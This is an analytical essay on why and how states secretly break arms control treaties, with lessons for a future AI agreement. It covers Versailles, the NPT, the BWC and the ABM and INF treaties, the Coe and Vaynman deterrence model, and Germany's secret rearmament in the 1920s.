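# When States Cheat on Arms Control Agreements, and What This Implies for an AI Agreement

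## What counts as cheating on an arms control agreement

Arms control agreements limit the weapons and forces that states may hold, and some governments that sign them secretly break them. An early example is Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies drew up after the First World War. The treaty barred Germany from making or importing tanks and cut its army to a fraction of its former size. In the 1920s and early 1930s, Germany's Weimar Republic secretly built and tested arms in the Soviet Union, according to a short Hoover Institution survey of treaty violations.

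Cheating here means a clandestine violation, one that a party to an agreement commits knowingly and hides while claiming to comply. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), who study four violators in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, note that Hitler rearmed in secret for two years and then disavowed the Versailles limits in 1935. From then on Germany's breach was open rather than clandestine, and its neighbours knew what they had previously only suspected. A government can also cheat without hiding the forbidden object, by refusing to admit that it breaks the agreement. In 1983 the United States discovered a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where a treaty on missile defence did not allow an early-warning radar. The radar was too large to hide from satellites for long, but Soviet officials refused for about six years to admit that it broke the treaty.

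Open withdrawal is one of several situations that can look like cheating from outside. Most modern arms control treaties let a party leave on a few months' notice, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that way in 2002 (Egel and Vaynman, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021). Withdrawing warns a government's rivals and frees them from their own obligations, and much of the attraction of cheating is that it avoids both. North Korea cheated first, pursuing a hidden uranium enrichment programme while it was a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and announced its withdrawal in January 2003, after the United States had found out about the programme.

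Parties may also disagree in good faith about what an agreement's words mean. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, which left room to argue about technologies that nobody had yet built. Its drafters expected such disputes and set up a joint commission where the two governments could discuss ambiguous situations. A state that is cheating can also exploit ambiguous wording, so a dispute over wording does not show whether a party is acting in good faith.

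States can also breach a treaty by accident, especially a detailed one with many small obligations. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, reproduced in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), required each side to report the movement of a missile no later than 48 hours after it ended. A clerk who sent the notice a day late would have put his country in breach. Other states lack the capacity to do what they have promised. One article of the ban on biological weapons, summarised in *Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), obliges each party to prevent biological weapons work anywhere in its territory. A government that barely controls its own provinces would struggle to do this.

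A clandestine violation differs from all of these in the violator's knowledge and intent, which outsiders rarely see directly. They learn of them from admissions, defectors and archives, often years later. Outsiders can also suspect more than is true. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors and filed false declarations, which were real breaches, and several governments inferred that it still held large stocks of forbidden weapons. After the 2003 invasion, Koch and colleagues write, coalition forces discovered that virtually all of these weapons were gone.

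### The agreements that recur

Most of the evidence comes from five agreements, of which the disarmament clauses of Versailles are the oldest. The central articles, reproduced in the Harvard Law School Library's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919), capped the German army at 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, and abolished conscription. Soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, which stopped Germany from building a large reserve by rotating young men quickly through the army. The clauses also dissolved the General Staff, banned poison gas and tanks, and limited arms production to factories that the Allies had approved. Another article, reprinted by the French Senate, banned any military or naval air force.

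Allied inspectors could go as often as they liked to "any point whatever in German territory", at Germany's expense. According to the annotated text in the State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, the air commission stopped work in March 1922, though a smaller committee carried on until August 1926. The naval commission dissolved in September 1924, and the military one left on 31 January 1927. The limits remained after that, but without resident inspectors. Versailles also fits awkwardly in the group because the victors imposed its terms and Germany did not cooperate in drafting them. Egel and Vaynman quote a classic definition of arms control, by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies".

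The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties agree not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so a reactor or an enrichment plant is lawful in itself. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

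The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out monitoring under the NPT through safeguards, which are accounting and inspection rules for checking that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, safeguards aim to detect any diversion of significant quantities of material in good time, and to deter diversion by the risk of early detection. For two decades, inspectors looked mainly at what governments declared.

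Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force while it ran a secret weapons programme. According to the IAEA, the discovery of that programme showed that inspectors must also look for undeclared material and activities. In May 1997 the IAEA board approved a Model Additional Protocol that gives the agency wider legal authority in states that accept it. At 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, and 144 of them also had additional protocols (IAEA, 2025).

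The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its central article, quoted in UNRCPD's *Biological Weapons*, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Legality therefore depends on purpose, so the same culture of anthrax may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention created no inspectorate. Parties agree to consult one another about problems, and a party that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Koch and colleagues cite the BWC as an agreement that may be hard to verify but could still be worth having for the norm it sets.

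The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also signed in 1972, bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. Each agreed not to build a missile defence of its whole territory. The treaty allowed each side two defended areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one area. Because a large radar takes years to build and could guide a nationwide defence, the parties also agreed to place new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. The treaty relied for monitoring on national technical means, which are tools such as satellites that a state can use without the other side's cooperation. Neither party could interfere with the other's monitoring or use deliberate concealment to impede it.

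The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further, banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The two sides eliminated 2,692 of them. The treaty also added on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit facilities in the inspected state. Each side could make 185 short-notice inspections in total, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Inspectors also permanently monitored the gates of one missile plant in each country. These rights ended on 31 May 2001, as the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) announced, but the ban continued.

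The contrast between 1972 and 1987 reflects the transparency-security trade-off, which Egel and Vaynman treat as a central obstacle to agreements. Monitoring good enough to prove compliance may also expose a state's weaknesses to its rivals. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Soviet leaders long resisted inspection partly for this reason and partly because they feared openness would weaken their authority at home. Satellites made some agreements possible without inspection, and in the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership changed its view of how much secrecy it needed.

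As of October 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of advanced AI, so any account of how states might cheat on one has to start from agreements on other subjects.

### Five suspected conditions

Five conditions might explain why a government signs an arms control agreement and then cheats: high military value, civilian cover, a closed political system, a low chance of detection and low expected penalties. They overlap with the questions that Koch and colleagues asked about each of their cases, but so far they are only hypotheses. A condition is not necessary for cheating if governments also cheat without it, and it does not help predict who cheats if it is just as common among states that complied.

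A banned capability has high military value if it would make a large difference in war or in deterring one. Repeated secret breaches over items of little military use would count against the hypothesis. Evidence that a government valued a weapon has to come from plans, budgets or threats that predate the breach, because if the only evidence is the cheating itself, the hypothesis cannot be proved wrong.

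Civilian cover is a lawful civilian activity that looks enough like the banned one to hide it. It is most available for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications, such as nuclear fuel plants, vaccine laboratories, and commercial aircraft. If cover matters, violations should be more frequent, or go undiscovered for longer, where the banned activity has a civilian counterpart. Finding equal rates of violation for weapons without one would be evidence against this. There is already some such evidence, since the Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty by building a ground-launched cruise missile, which has no obvious peaceful use.

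The claim about closed political systems has two versions. Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments are more prone to violate agreements because they are secretive and accountable to no one. The Hoover Institution survey says that secret violations are especially hard to monitor in dictatorships and closed societies. A state could be hard to monitor without being more inclined to cheat. It would be evidence against the first version if democracies cheated as often as dictatorships when they faced similar threats and similar agreements. Weimar Germany is one democracy that cheated. Koch and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of its elected leaders, or to their sympathy for an army determined to evade the treaty. That may be right, but it implies that elections alone are not much of a safeguard.

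A government should be more likely to cheat if, when it begins, it expects to escape detection, whether or not it is later caught. A state that cheated while expecting discovery would be a counterexample, and the Soviet Union's Krasnoyarsk radar looks like such a case. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, American officials thought an illegal early-warning radar very unlikely because detection was nearly certain. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet leadership built one anyway because it expected a response it could tolerate.

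On that reading, the hypothesis depends more on low expected penalties. It would be weakened if governments that expected severe punishment cheated about as often as those that expected only a diplomatic protest. Whether a penalty is low depends on what the violator hopes to gain, a comparison that a formal model of the decision can make explicit. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons through years of sanctions, but this doesn't necessarily refute the hypothesis, because a regime that believes its survival is at stake may consider sanctions a low penalty.

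The list may also be incomplete. Koch and colleagues give weight to two factors it leaves out: whether the government accepted the agreement under duress, and whether the violator cared more about breaking the rules than the other parties cared about enforcing them. Duress fits Weimar Germany and Iraq well, and is a rival explanation for both. If a forced signature explains a violation better than the five conditions do, that violation is not good evidence for the conditions.

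### The selection problem

Historians can study only the violations that somebody discovered, so all of this evidence leaves out governments that cheated and were never caught. Most studies also leave out governments that had strong reasons to cheat but complied. More case studies of the same kind cannot correct these omissions.

Suppose ten states are known to have broken a treaty, and detection was weak in all ten cases. Those cases alone don't show how often states cheat when detection is weak. If 90 other parties faced the same odds of detection and complied, the rate is one in ten. If only two others did, it is ten in twelve. The ten case histories would be the same in both situations. They give P(condition | cheated and caught), while anyone designing an agreement wants P(cheated | condition). If 20 of the 90 apparent compliers were cheating undetected, the true rate is 30 in 100, three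 times the recorded rate.

The distortion could run in either direction. If closed states hide their violations better, more of their cheating is missing from the record, and the link between closure and cheating looks weaker than it is. If intelligence agencies watch hostile dictatorships more closely than friendly democracies, the link looks stronger than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

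Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may look skewed because every case in it is a violation. They answer that agreements nobody ever violated are "rare indeed", and name the disarmament of Germany and Japan after 1945 as exceptions. This answer is only partly convincing, because it counts violated agreements rather than the states that violated them. The NPT counts as a violated treaty, yet nearly every state belongs to it and only a handful have tried to build a bomb in breach of it. Egel and Vaynman similarly observe that North Korea's departure from the NPT did not start a rush by other states to get nuclear weapons, and that Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many states to copy it.

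Two kinds of evidence reduce the problem. The first is cases where a state complied despite having a real motive and some opportunity to cheat, so a country with no interest in nuclear weapons doesn't count. The destruction of the INF missiles under inspection may be one such case, because both governments had thought those missiles worth deploying a few years earlier. The second is statistical work on all states known to have sought nuclear weapons, including those that never signed a treaty and those that gave up. This work allows comparisons, such as between democracies and dictatorships, that can't be made from a collection of notorious violators. Even these datasets leave out any programme that nobody has found, and later disclosures can change the count. For example, the full extent of Iraq's secret nuclear work became known only after a defector spoke in 1995.

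## How a government might weigh the decision to cheat

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses a formal model to work out when a government would gain by cheating. In the model, two rival states divide a set of disputed benefits in each period. One of them could secretly arm, and the other watches for signs of it. The monitoring state can stop bargaining and take costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. Under an arms control deal, the monitored state refrains from arming and in return gets a larger share of the benefits than it otherwise would. It loses that larger share if the monitoring state catches it arming.

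### When a deal holds without inspections

Some deals rely only on national technical means and spies. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where

- δ (between 0 and 1) is how much a state values the next period compared with the present one;
- λ is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds;
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects a period of arming that has not succeeded;
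- S is the value that the deal saves the two sides together, compared with its collapse;
- k is the cost of one period of arming;
- G is how much better off the monitored state would be newly armed than punished.

The left-hand side is the expected loss from one period of cheating, and the right-hand side is the expected gain. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, because it would rather let the deal collapse than offer more. A cheating state loses this reward if the other side detects the arming. It also loses it if the arming succeeds, because Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its weapons to gain bargaining power. The term in square brackets adds the probabilities of these two outcomes.

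That assumption fits a nuclear test better than it fits a secret weapon, such as the Soviet Union's biological weapons. A state that built a weapon and kept it hidden might also keep the reward for compliance. Deterring such a state would require better detection than the formula implies.

These numbers are invented for illustration. If δ is 0.95 and the disputed benefits are worth 1 in each period, their total value over time is 1/(1−0.95), or 20. The deal's collapse would bring a war or an arms race that leaves the monitoring state with 13 and the monitored state with 5. The remaining 2 is lost, so S = 2. If the monitored state armed first, it could secure 13, so G = 13 − 5 = 8. Each period of arming costs 0.05 and has a one in ten chance of success.

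The expected gain from a period of cheating is then 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.05 = 0.71. The expected loss is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. The two are equal when τ is 0.52/1.71, or about 0.30 per period. Detection therefore does not have to be nearly certain to make cheating not worth the risk. At this rate, a state that kept arming until it succeeded or was caught would succeed about 27% of the time.

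| Change to the example | λ | S | G | Detection rate needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| The weapon is worth more | 0.1 | 2 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Collapse costs the monitoring state less | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Arming succeeds faster | 0.2 | 2 | 8 | 0.72 |
| Punishment is milder | 0.1 | 1 | 7 | 0.61 |
| The weapon is worth more and collapse costs the monitoring state less | 0.1 | 1 | 16 | Above 1, so impossible |

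When the gain from the weapon doubles, the monitoring state has to detect cheating about three times in four. Coe and Vaynman apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons and argue that holding a technically proficient state to a hundred warheads takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because cheating shifts the balance of power more when the limit is zero.

If the agreement's collapse would harm the monitoring state less, that state has less reason to reward compliance, and the other state has less to lose by cheating. If states can arm faster, they also need better detection, because a violator is more likely to finish arming before anyone notices.

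If the punishment is milder and collapse leaves the violator with 6 instead of 5, S and G both fall by 1 and the detection rate needed doubles. By the formula, the harm done by a milder punishment is proportional to τ. Harsh penalties add little deterrence if the violator expects nobody to notice, and good detection adds little if the penalty is negligible.

In the last row of the table, even certain detection would not deter cheating, because a single period of arming offers more than the whole reward for compliance. Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful, arguing that if inspections carried no military risk, some level of imperfect monitoring would always be enough, however great the temptation. But their proofs, in an appendix, assume that λ and k are very small, so little arming can happen before the other side reacts. The result is less reassuring for a capability that a state could acquire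 all at once.

### How inspections can make a deal unsafe

If satellites and spies cannot reach the detection rate needed, the monitored state can open itself to inspection. The transparency-security trade-off then applies, and inspectors may learn enough that the monitoring state comes to prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman express this as a further condition, which a deal with inspections must also meet:

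1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here W is what the monitoring state would get from conflict while the monitored state is open to inspection. N is what the monitored state would get once it had armed, and V is what it would get if it expelled the inspectors and then failed to arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already divided. The monitoring state can leave the deal by attacking, and the monitored state can leave it by expelling the inspectors and arming. If these two options are together worth more than the total available, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal.

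In the example, N is 13 and V is 5, so the condition holds only while W is at most about 14.25. Against a closed opponent, the monitoring state would get 13 from conflict. A deal could survive if inspections thorough enough to deter cheating raised this to 14, but not if they raised it to 15, because any level of openness would then be either too low to deter cheating or too high to be safe.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the banned item is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors then need access to more places. It is also worse when those places hold other secrets. They compare a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The first would mean inspecting reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, which are typically large and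 few. The second could mean searching many military bases, since the work is small in scale and can pass for conventional explosives testing.

A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In the model, a state without a deal stays closed even though everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War largely to protect Saddam Hussein's regime from overthrow.

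The talks that led to the INF Treaty show how negotiators can reduce the danger. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed intrusive inspection of only one production facility. It also devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The United States knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but judged the remaining risk acceptable.

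Generalising from devices of this kind, Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that the monitored state must be able to confirm that a tool collects only the agreed information, which is difficult if its rival has to reveal how the tool works. Better satellites avoid this problem because they expose only what they would have exposed anyway. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites explain why a proposed freeze on missile forces failed in 1964 while the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Technology that collects more information during an inspection can instead make an agreement harder to reach.

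It is less certain how often the trade-off prevents agreements. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Coe and Vaynman test their explanation on Iraq, the period between the world wars and the Cold War, and note that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused, and three cases are too few to show how often it prevents agreements.

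### Where the five conditions fit

High military value corresponds to G. Civilian cover lowers τ because the monitoring state has more trouble telling lawful activity from banned activity. It may also raise λ and lower k if a state can convert civilian factories quickly. A closed political system also lowers τ, and it makes inspection more dangerous because inspectors would see more that the government wants to hide. Weak detection odds correspond to a low τ. Low expected penalties appear in the violator's payoff after punishment, which affects both S and G.

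The five conditions are therefore not independent. Civilian cover and political closure work partly by making detection less likely, so a case with civilian cover, political closure and weak detection should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence. The model also implies that no condition matters by itself. A state has little temptation to cheat, even for a valuable weapon, if it would be caught quickly and face serious consequences. It may also comply when detection is very weak if it has little to gain from the weapon.

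The model does not account well for regime type. In it, a dictatorship and a democracy with the same payoffs make the same decision, so it supports the claim that closed states are harder to monitor but provides no evidence on whether they are more inclined to cheat. A dictator who cares more about his own survival than about the country's welfare would have different payoffs, but the model cannot be used to determine them.

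The model also leaves out leaders' misperceptions. Coe and Vaynman assume that both sides know every quantity in the model, and that the only secret is whether the monitored state is arming. A real government acts on its own estimate of the detection rate. In the example, a leader who believed τ was 0.10 when it was really 0.40 would cheat on a deal that should have held. The monitoring state can make mistakes too, but the model excludes false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would not change their results, though many would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state that complied might be punished anyway.

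These omissions matter because the model does not itself explain broken agreements. In the deals that Coe and Vaynman analyse, the monitored state never cheats. They set aside deals under which it sometimes cheats, because wherever such a deal is possible, so is one that nobody breaks. A secret violation must therefore have a cause outside the model. One side may have misjudged the payoffs, or the payoffs may have changed since the signing. A defeated state may have had no real choice but to sign. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman suggests that political upheaval can also leave a government unsure whether an old adversary still wants to cheat, and that the government may then risk a deal with intrusive monitoring. Some of those adversaries will presumably cheat.

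The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out differing interests within a state. During the INF talks, Soviet political leaders concluded that their officers resisted inspection mainly to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The officers had more to lose from openness than the country did. A faction could likewise favour cheating even when the government as a whole would lose by it.

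### Whether most breaches are deliberate

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, doubt that calculations of this kind explain most failures to comply. They think states rarely violate a treaty deliberately. More often, the wording is unclear, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the treaty requires social and economic changes that take years. Later writers call this the managerial theory, because it treats non-compliance as a problem to manage through consultation and technical help.

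Chayes and Chayes give several reasons to expect compliance. Reconsidering every commitment takes a lot of effort, so officials tend to follow an established rule until something important changes. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and they feel some obligation to keep their word. A treaty can also worsen the consequences of building a weapon. Chayes and Chayes argue that without the ABM Treaty, a Soviet missile defence would have brought a limited American response, whereas building one in breach of the treaty would have damaged the whole relationship. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, signing lowers the violator's payoff after punishment.

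They treat the tendency to comply as a working assumption, and acknowledge that nobody can measure the general level of compliance. Their arms control examples are mostly cases where it was unclear whether a state had broken the rules. They think almost all the violations that the United States alleged against the Soviet Union each year were debatable, with the Krasnoyarsk radar as the exception. The United States also tested limits. After SALT I, it put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them, although it had promised not to use deliberate concealment. SALT II later banned shelters that impeded monitoring.

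In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance with treaties is generally high but think this proves little about whether enforcement matters. They compare governments to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time and switches to easier music. The orchestra may still make few mistakes, but that doesn't show that rehearsals are useless. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may avoid those that would need strong enforcement.

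Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties need heavier punishment, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model of two states that each start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to support a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

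By this standard, several well-kept arms control agreements required little. SALT I froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. SALT II required real cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues' example of a demanding agreement is the naval limits of the 1920s, which Japan often broke in secret.

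The INF Treaty fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less well. It required far more than the SALT agreements but had no formal enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues admit that there is "no easy answer" to this, but suggest that the treaty was shallower than it looked because the Soviet political system was changing. They may be right, but their theory would be hard to refute if any treaty that states kept could be called shallow. States may also have expected punishment even though the treaty specified none. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai takes the work of Downs and colleagues to show that the expectation of punishment supported some American-Soviet agreements that lacked written penalties.

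The managerial theory implies that deliberate secret breaches are rare and that a government should consider innocent explanations before it accuses another of cheating. Clearer wording and technical assistance would prevent many ordinary failures, but they would not stop a government that understands the rule and hides what it is doing. Chayes and Chayes rely on transparency to deter such a government. They argue that likely discovery reduces the expected benefit of cheating, whatever the prospect of sanctions. This is plausible where rivals can cancel the advantage by arming themselves, but it still depends on somebody responding, as Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 article that Downs and colleagues cite.

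The enforcement theory of Downs and colleagues implies that secret breaches should occur mostly under agreements that demand a large sacrifice and carry weak punishment. If so, a good record under undemanding agreements would be weak evidence that states would comply with a stricter one. The sacrifice can also differ among parties to the same treaty, since the NPT requires a government that wants nuclear weapons to give up far more than one that never wanted them.

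## Germany's secret rearmament and the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s

While Germany was secretly evading the Versailles limits, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their own warships. They mostly kept to this agreement until Japan gave formal notice that it would leave.

The Treaty of Versailles capped the German army, banned an air force, and limited the navy to 15,000 men, six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, with no submarines. A ship built to replace a battleship could displace at most 10,000 tons, according to the text in the U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*. The treaty also banned heavy artillery, paramilitary organisations and the import or export of arms.

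### How Germany evaded the limits

The army destroyed almost all of its tanks, armoured cars and heavy artillery, as the treaty required, but tried to keep its skilled people. It reopened the banned General Staff as the Truppenamt, or Troops Office, under General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926. According to Koch and colleagues, the treaty's long enlistment terms backfired by helping to produce a tightly knit professional force that could later train and lead a much larger one. Paramilitary groups, which included many demobilised soldiers, made up part of the shortfall in troops. The army gave one of them, the "black Reichswehr", weapons, money and training, according to a note in German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919).

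Allied inspectors had no rights outside Germany, so German firms did much of their forbidden work abroad. The arms manufacturer Krupp developed guns and tanks at plants it owned in Sweden and the Netherlands. From 1925 its designers, working under a false name, drew up tanks that they called light, medium and heavy tractors. Some of the work abroad was probably legal because, as Koch and colleagues point out, the treaty did not explicitly stop German-owned firms from producing arms in other countries. But Krupp also shipped artillery shells home from the Soviet Union, and the treaty banned arms imports.

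The Soviet Union was not a party to Versailles, and it shared Germany's hostility to Poland. After the two governments normalised relations in 1922, their armies secretly agreed to cooperate. *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes how German firms first took over Soviet factories, mostly without success, and how the two armies then set up joint bases. The German military ran a flying school from 1925 at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived there over the years, and all seven German aircraft manufacturers sent prototypes for testing. At Kama, a tank school in Kazan, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs that led to most of the tanks Germany built during the Second World War.

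Scientists from both countries also experimented with chemical weapons at Tomka, near Samara, and at a site near Moscow. The results convinced German commanders that gas did not suit the mobile warfare they were planning. The Soviet Union got training for its officers and access to German designs in return for the use of its territory. The bases closed in 1933.

Inside Germany, civil aviation provided cover for military aviation. At an Allied meeting in 1919, one participant warned that Germany might be creating an offensive force "under the guise of civil aviation", according to the minutes in the U.S. State Department's *Paris Peace Conf. 180.03501/52*. From May 1922, Germany could make and sell aircraft again under rules supervised by an Allied committee, according to the U.S. State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*. The state airline Lufthansa, founded in 1926, gave the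 armed forces a way to train crews and test aircraft. The navy paid for a flying service called Severa, whose veteran pilots exercised with the fleet and taught about a dozen young officers a year to fly. The navy also bought an aircraft company to test "commercial" aeroplanes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers, according to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*.

Submarines had no civilian counterpart, so the navy developed them through foreign companies. Three German shipyards, subsidized by the navy, ran a design bureau in the Netherlands that kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm. In 1926 the navy arranged for a shipyard in Cádiz, Spain, to build one of the bureau's designs, which gave German technicians practice and the navy a prototype. By 1934, the navy had the parts for twelve submarines ready for assembly at its Kiel base.

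The German authorities also obstructed inspections at home. The Allies had asked Germany to set up a liaison committee to coordinate disarmament, and its first head was a general who strongly opposed the treaty. The committee's officers delayed visits and almost always gave advance warning of "surprise" inspections. For most of 1923, Germany refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors because France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, over unpaid reparations.

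Coe and Vaynman nonetheless cite British and French officials of the 1920s who thought the inspections had worked. The military commission's final report, in January 1927, was much harsher: "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". Both views are partly right. The inspectors got large weapons inside Germany destroyed, but they could not stop Germans from learning to build and use new ones abroad.

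### Who knew, and how it came out

Germany's parliament, the Reichstag, had little control over the army. Seeckt reportedly tried to hide his evasions from the civilian government, and historians disagree about how far he succeeded. Johnson, in War on the Rocks, describes the government of 1926 as largely ignorant of the army's work in the Soviet Union. Koch and colleagues find strong evidence that Gustav Stresemann, chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister for six years, knew of many violations and approved of them. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Stresemann could have known much that most ministers did not.

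The Soviet connection came out because the aircraft maker Junkers lost heavily on a factory near Moscow and the company's owner leaked details to members of the Reichstag. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story on 3 December 1926. Later that month Philipp Scheidemann, a Social Democrat and former head of government, described the evasions in a long Reichstag speech. The cabinet lost a vote of no confidence, though the chancellor, Wilhelm Marx, soon formed another.

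According to Koch and colleagues, the Allies had long known everything in Scheidemann's speech except the cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the speech changed nothing. The Allies withdrew their military inspectors under a protocol dated 12 December, nine days after the *Guardian* report, according to the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*.

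The next exposure, in 1927, also began with a failing business. Captain Walter Lohmann, of the navy's transport division, controlled secret funds of about $30 million, most of it from the sale of scrapped warships. He had chosen his only auditor himself, and the auditor had no authority to question his decisions. Between 1923 and 1927, Lohmann financed nearly all of the navy's secret projects, including the submarine bureau and Severa, and started some without telling his superiors.

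As the money ran down, he tried to make more through commercial ventures. One, a company set up to take the British bacon market from the Danes, was bankrupt by mid-1927. Another, the film company Phoebus, received more than $2.5 million. In August 1927 Kurd Wenkel, a financial journalist at the *Berliner Tageblatt*, revealed the navy's support for Phoebus, with help from a former director who had resigned in disgust.

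Wenkel thought the navy was trying to strengthen the German right, and did not know that Lohmann's main job was to evade the treaty. To keep the evasion secret, the cabinet pressured the newspaper, and Marx asked party leaders to stay silent. Lohmann was forced to retire but avoided a court martial, partly because a trial might have revealed the violations. In the Reichstag, only the Communist deputy Ernst Schneller accused the navy of breaking the treaty. He was right about the submarine in Spain, but he also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping it prepare an attack on the Soviet Union, and the mainstream German press ignored him. The CIA history found no sign in German Foreign Ministry records that the British or French embassies raised the matter.

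After the scandal, the cabinet put secret armament under a commission that included the finance minister and the heads of the army and navy. From then on the cabinet shared responsibility for the cheating, whatever ministers had known before. Spending on the illegal work rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. According to the navy's own outline history, which PHDN reproduces from the Nuremberg trial record, the work from 1928 had the government's "tacit approval" but took place "behind the backs of the legislative bodies".

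Germany's press was free enough to expose parts of the secret rearmament programme, but journalists who did so risked prosecution and prison. In 1929 Carl von Ossietzky, who edited the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, ran an article by Walter Kreiser about hidden military work in German aviation. In 1931 Germany's supreme court convicted both men of betraying military secrets and sentenced them to eighteen months in prison. Ossietzky later received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935.

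### What the cheating cost Germany

The Allies had known for years that Germany was not complying. In December 1924 their control commission reported that Germany had rebuilt the General Staff, was training volunteers and held too much military equipment. When Britain and France had threatened to occupy German territory in 1920 and again in 1921, Germany had given way on many of their demands. The occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 was less useful for disarmament than those threats. It led Germany to shut out French and Belgian inspectors, and the Reichstag voted emergency funds that the armed forces used to exceed the treaty limits.

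By the mid-1920s, many in Britain thought the treaty too harsh, and British leaders worried more about the Soviet Union than about Germany. France took violations more seriously but gradually lost the will to insist on compliance. In October 1925 the former enemies signed the Locarno Pact, in which Germany agreed to respect the demilitarisation of the Rhineland, the region bordering France and Belgium. Allied troops left part of the Rhineland a few months later, and the last inspectors left Germany in January 1927 with most of the complaints unresolved. The League of Nations became responsible for compliance and, in the words of Koch and colleagues, "did precisely nothing". Krupp's secret design bureau moved back to the company's main site in Essen.

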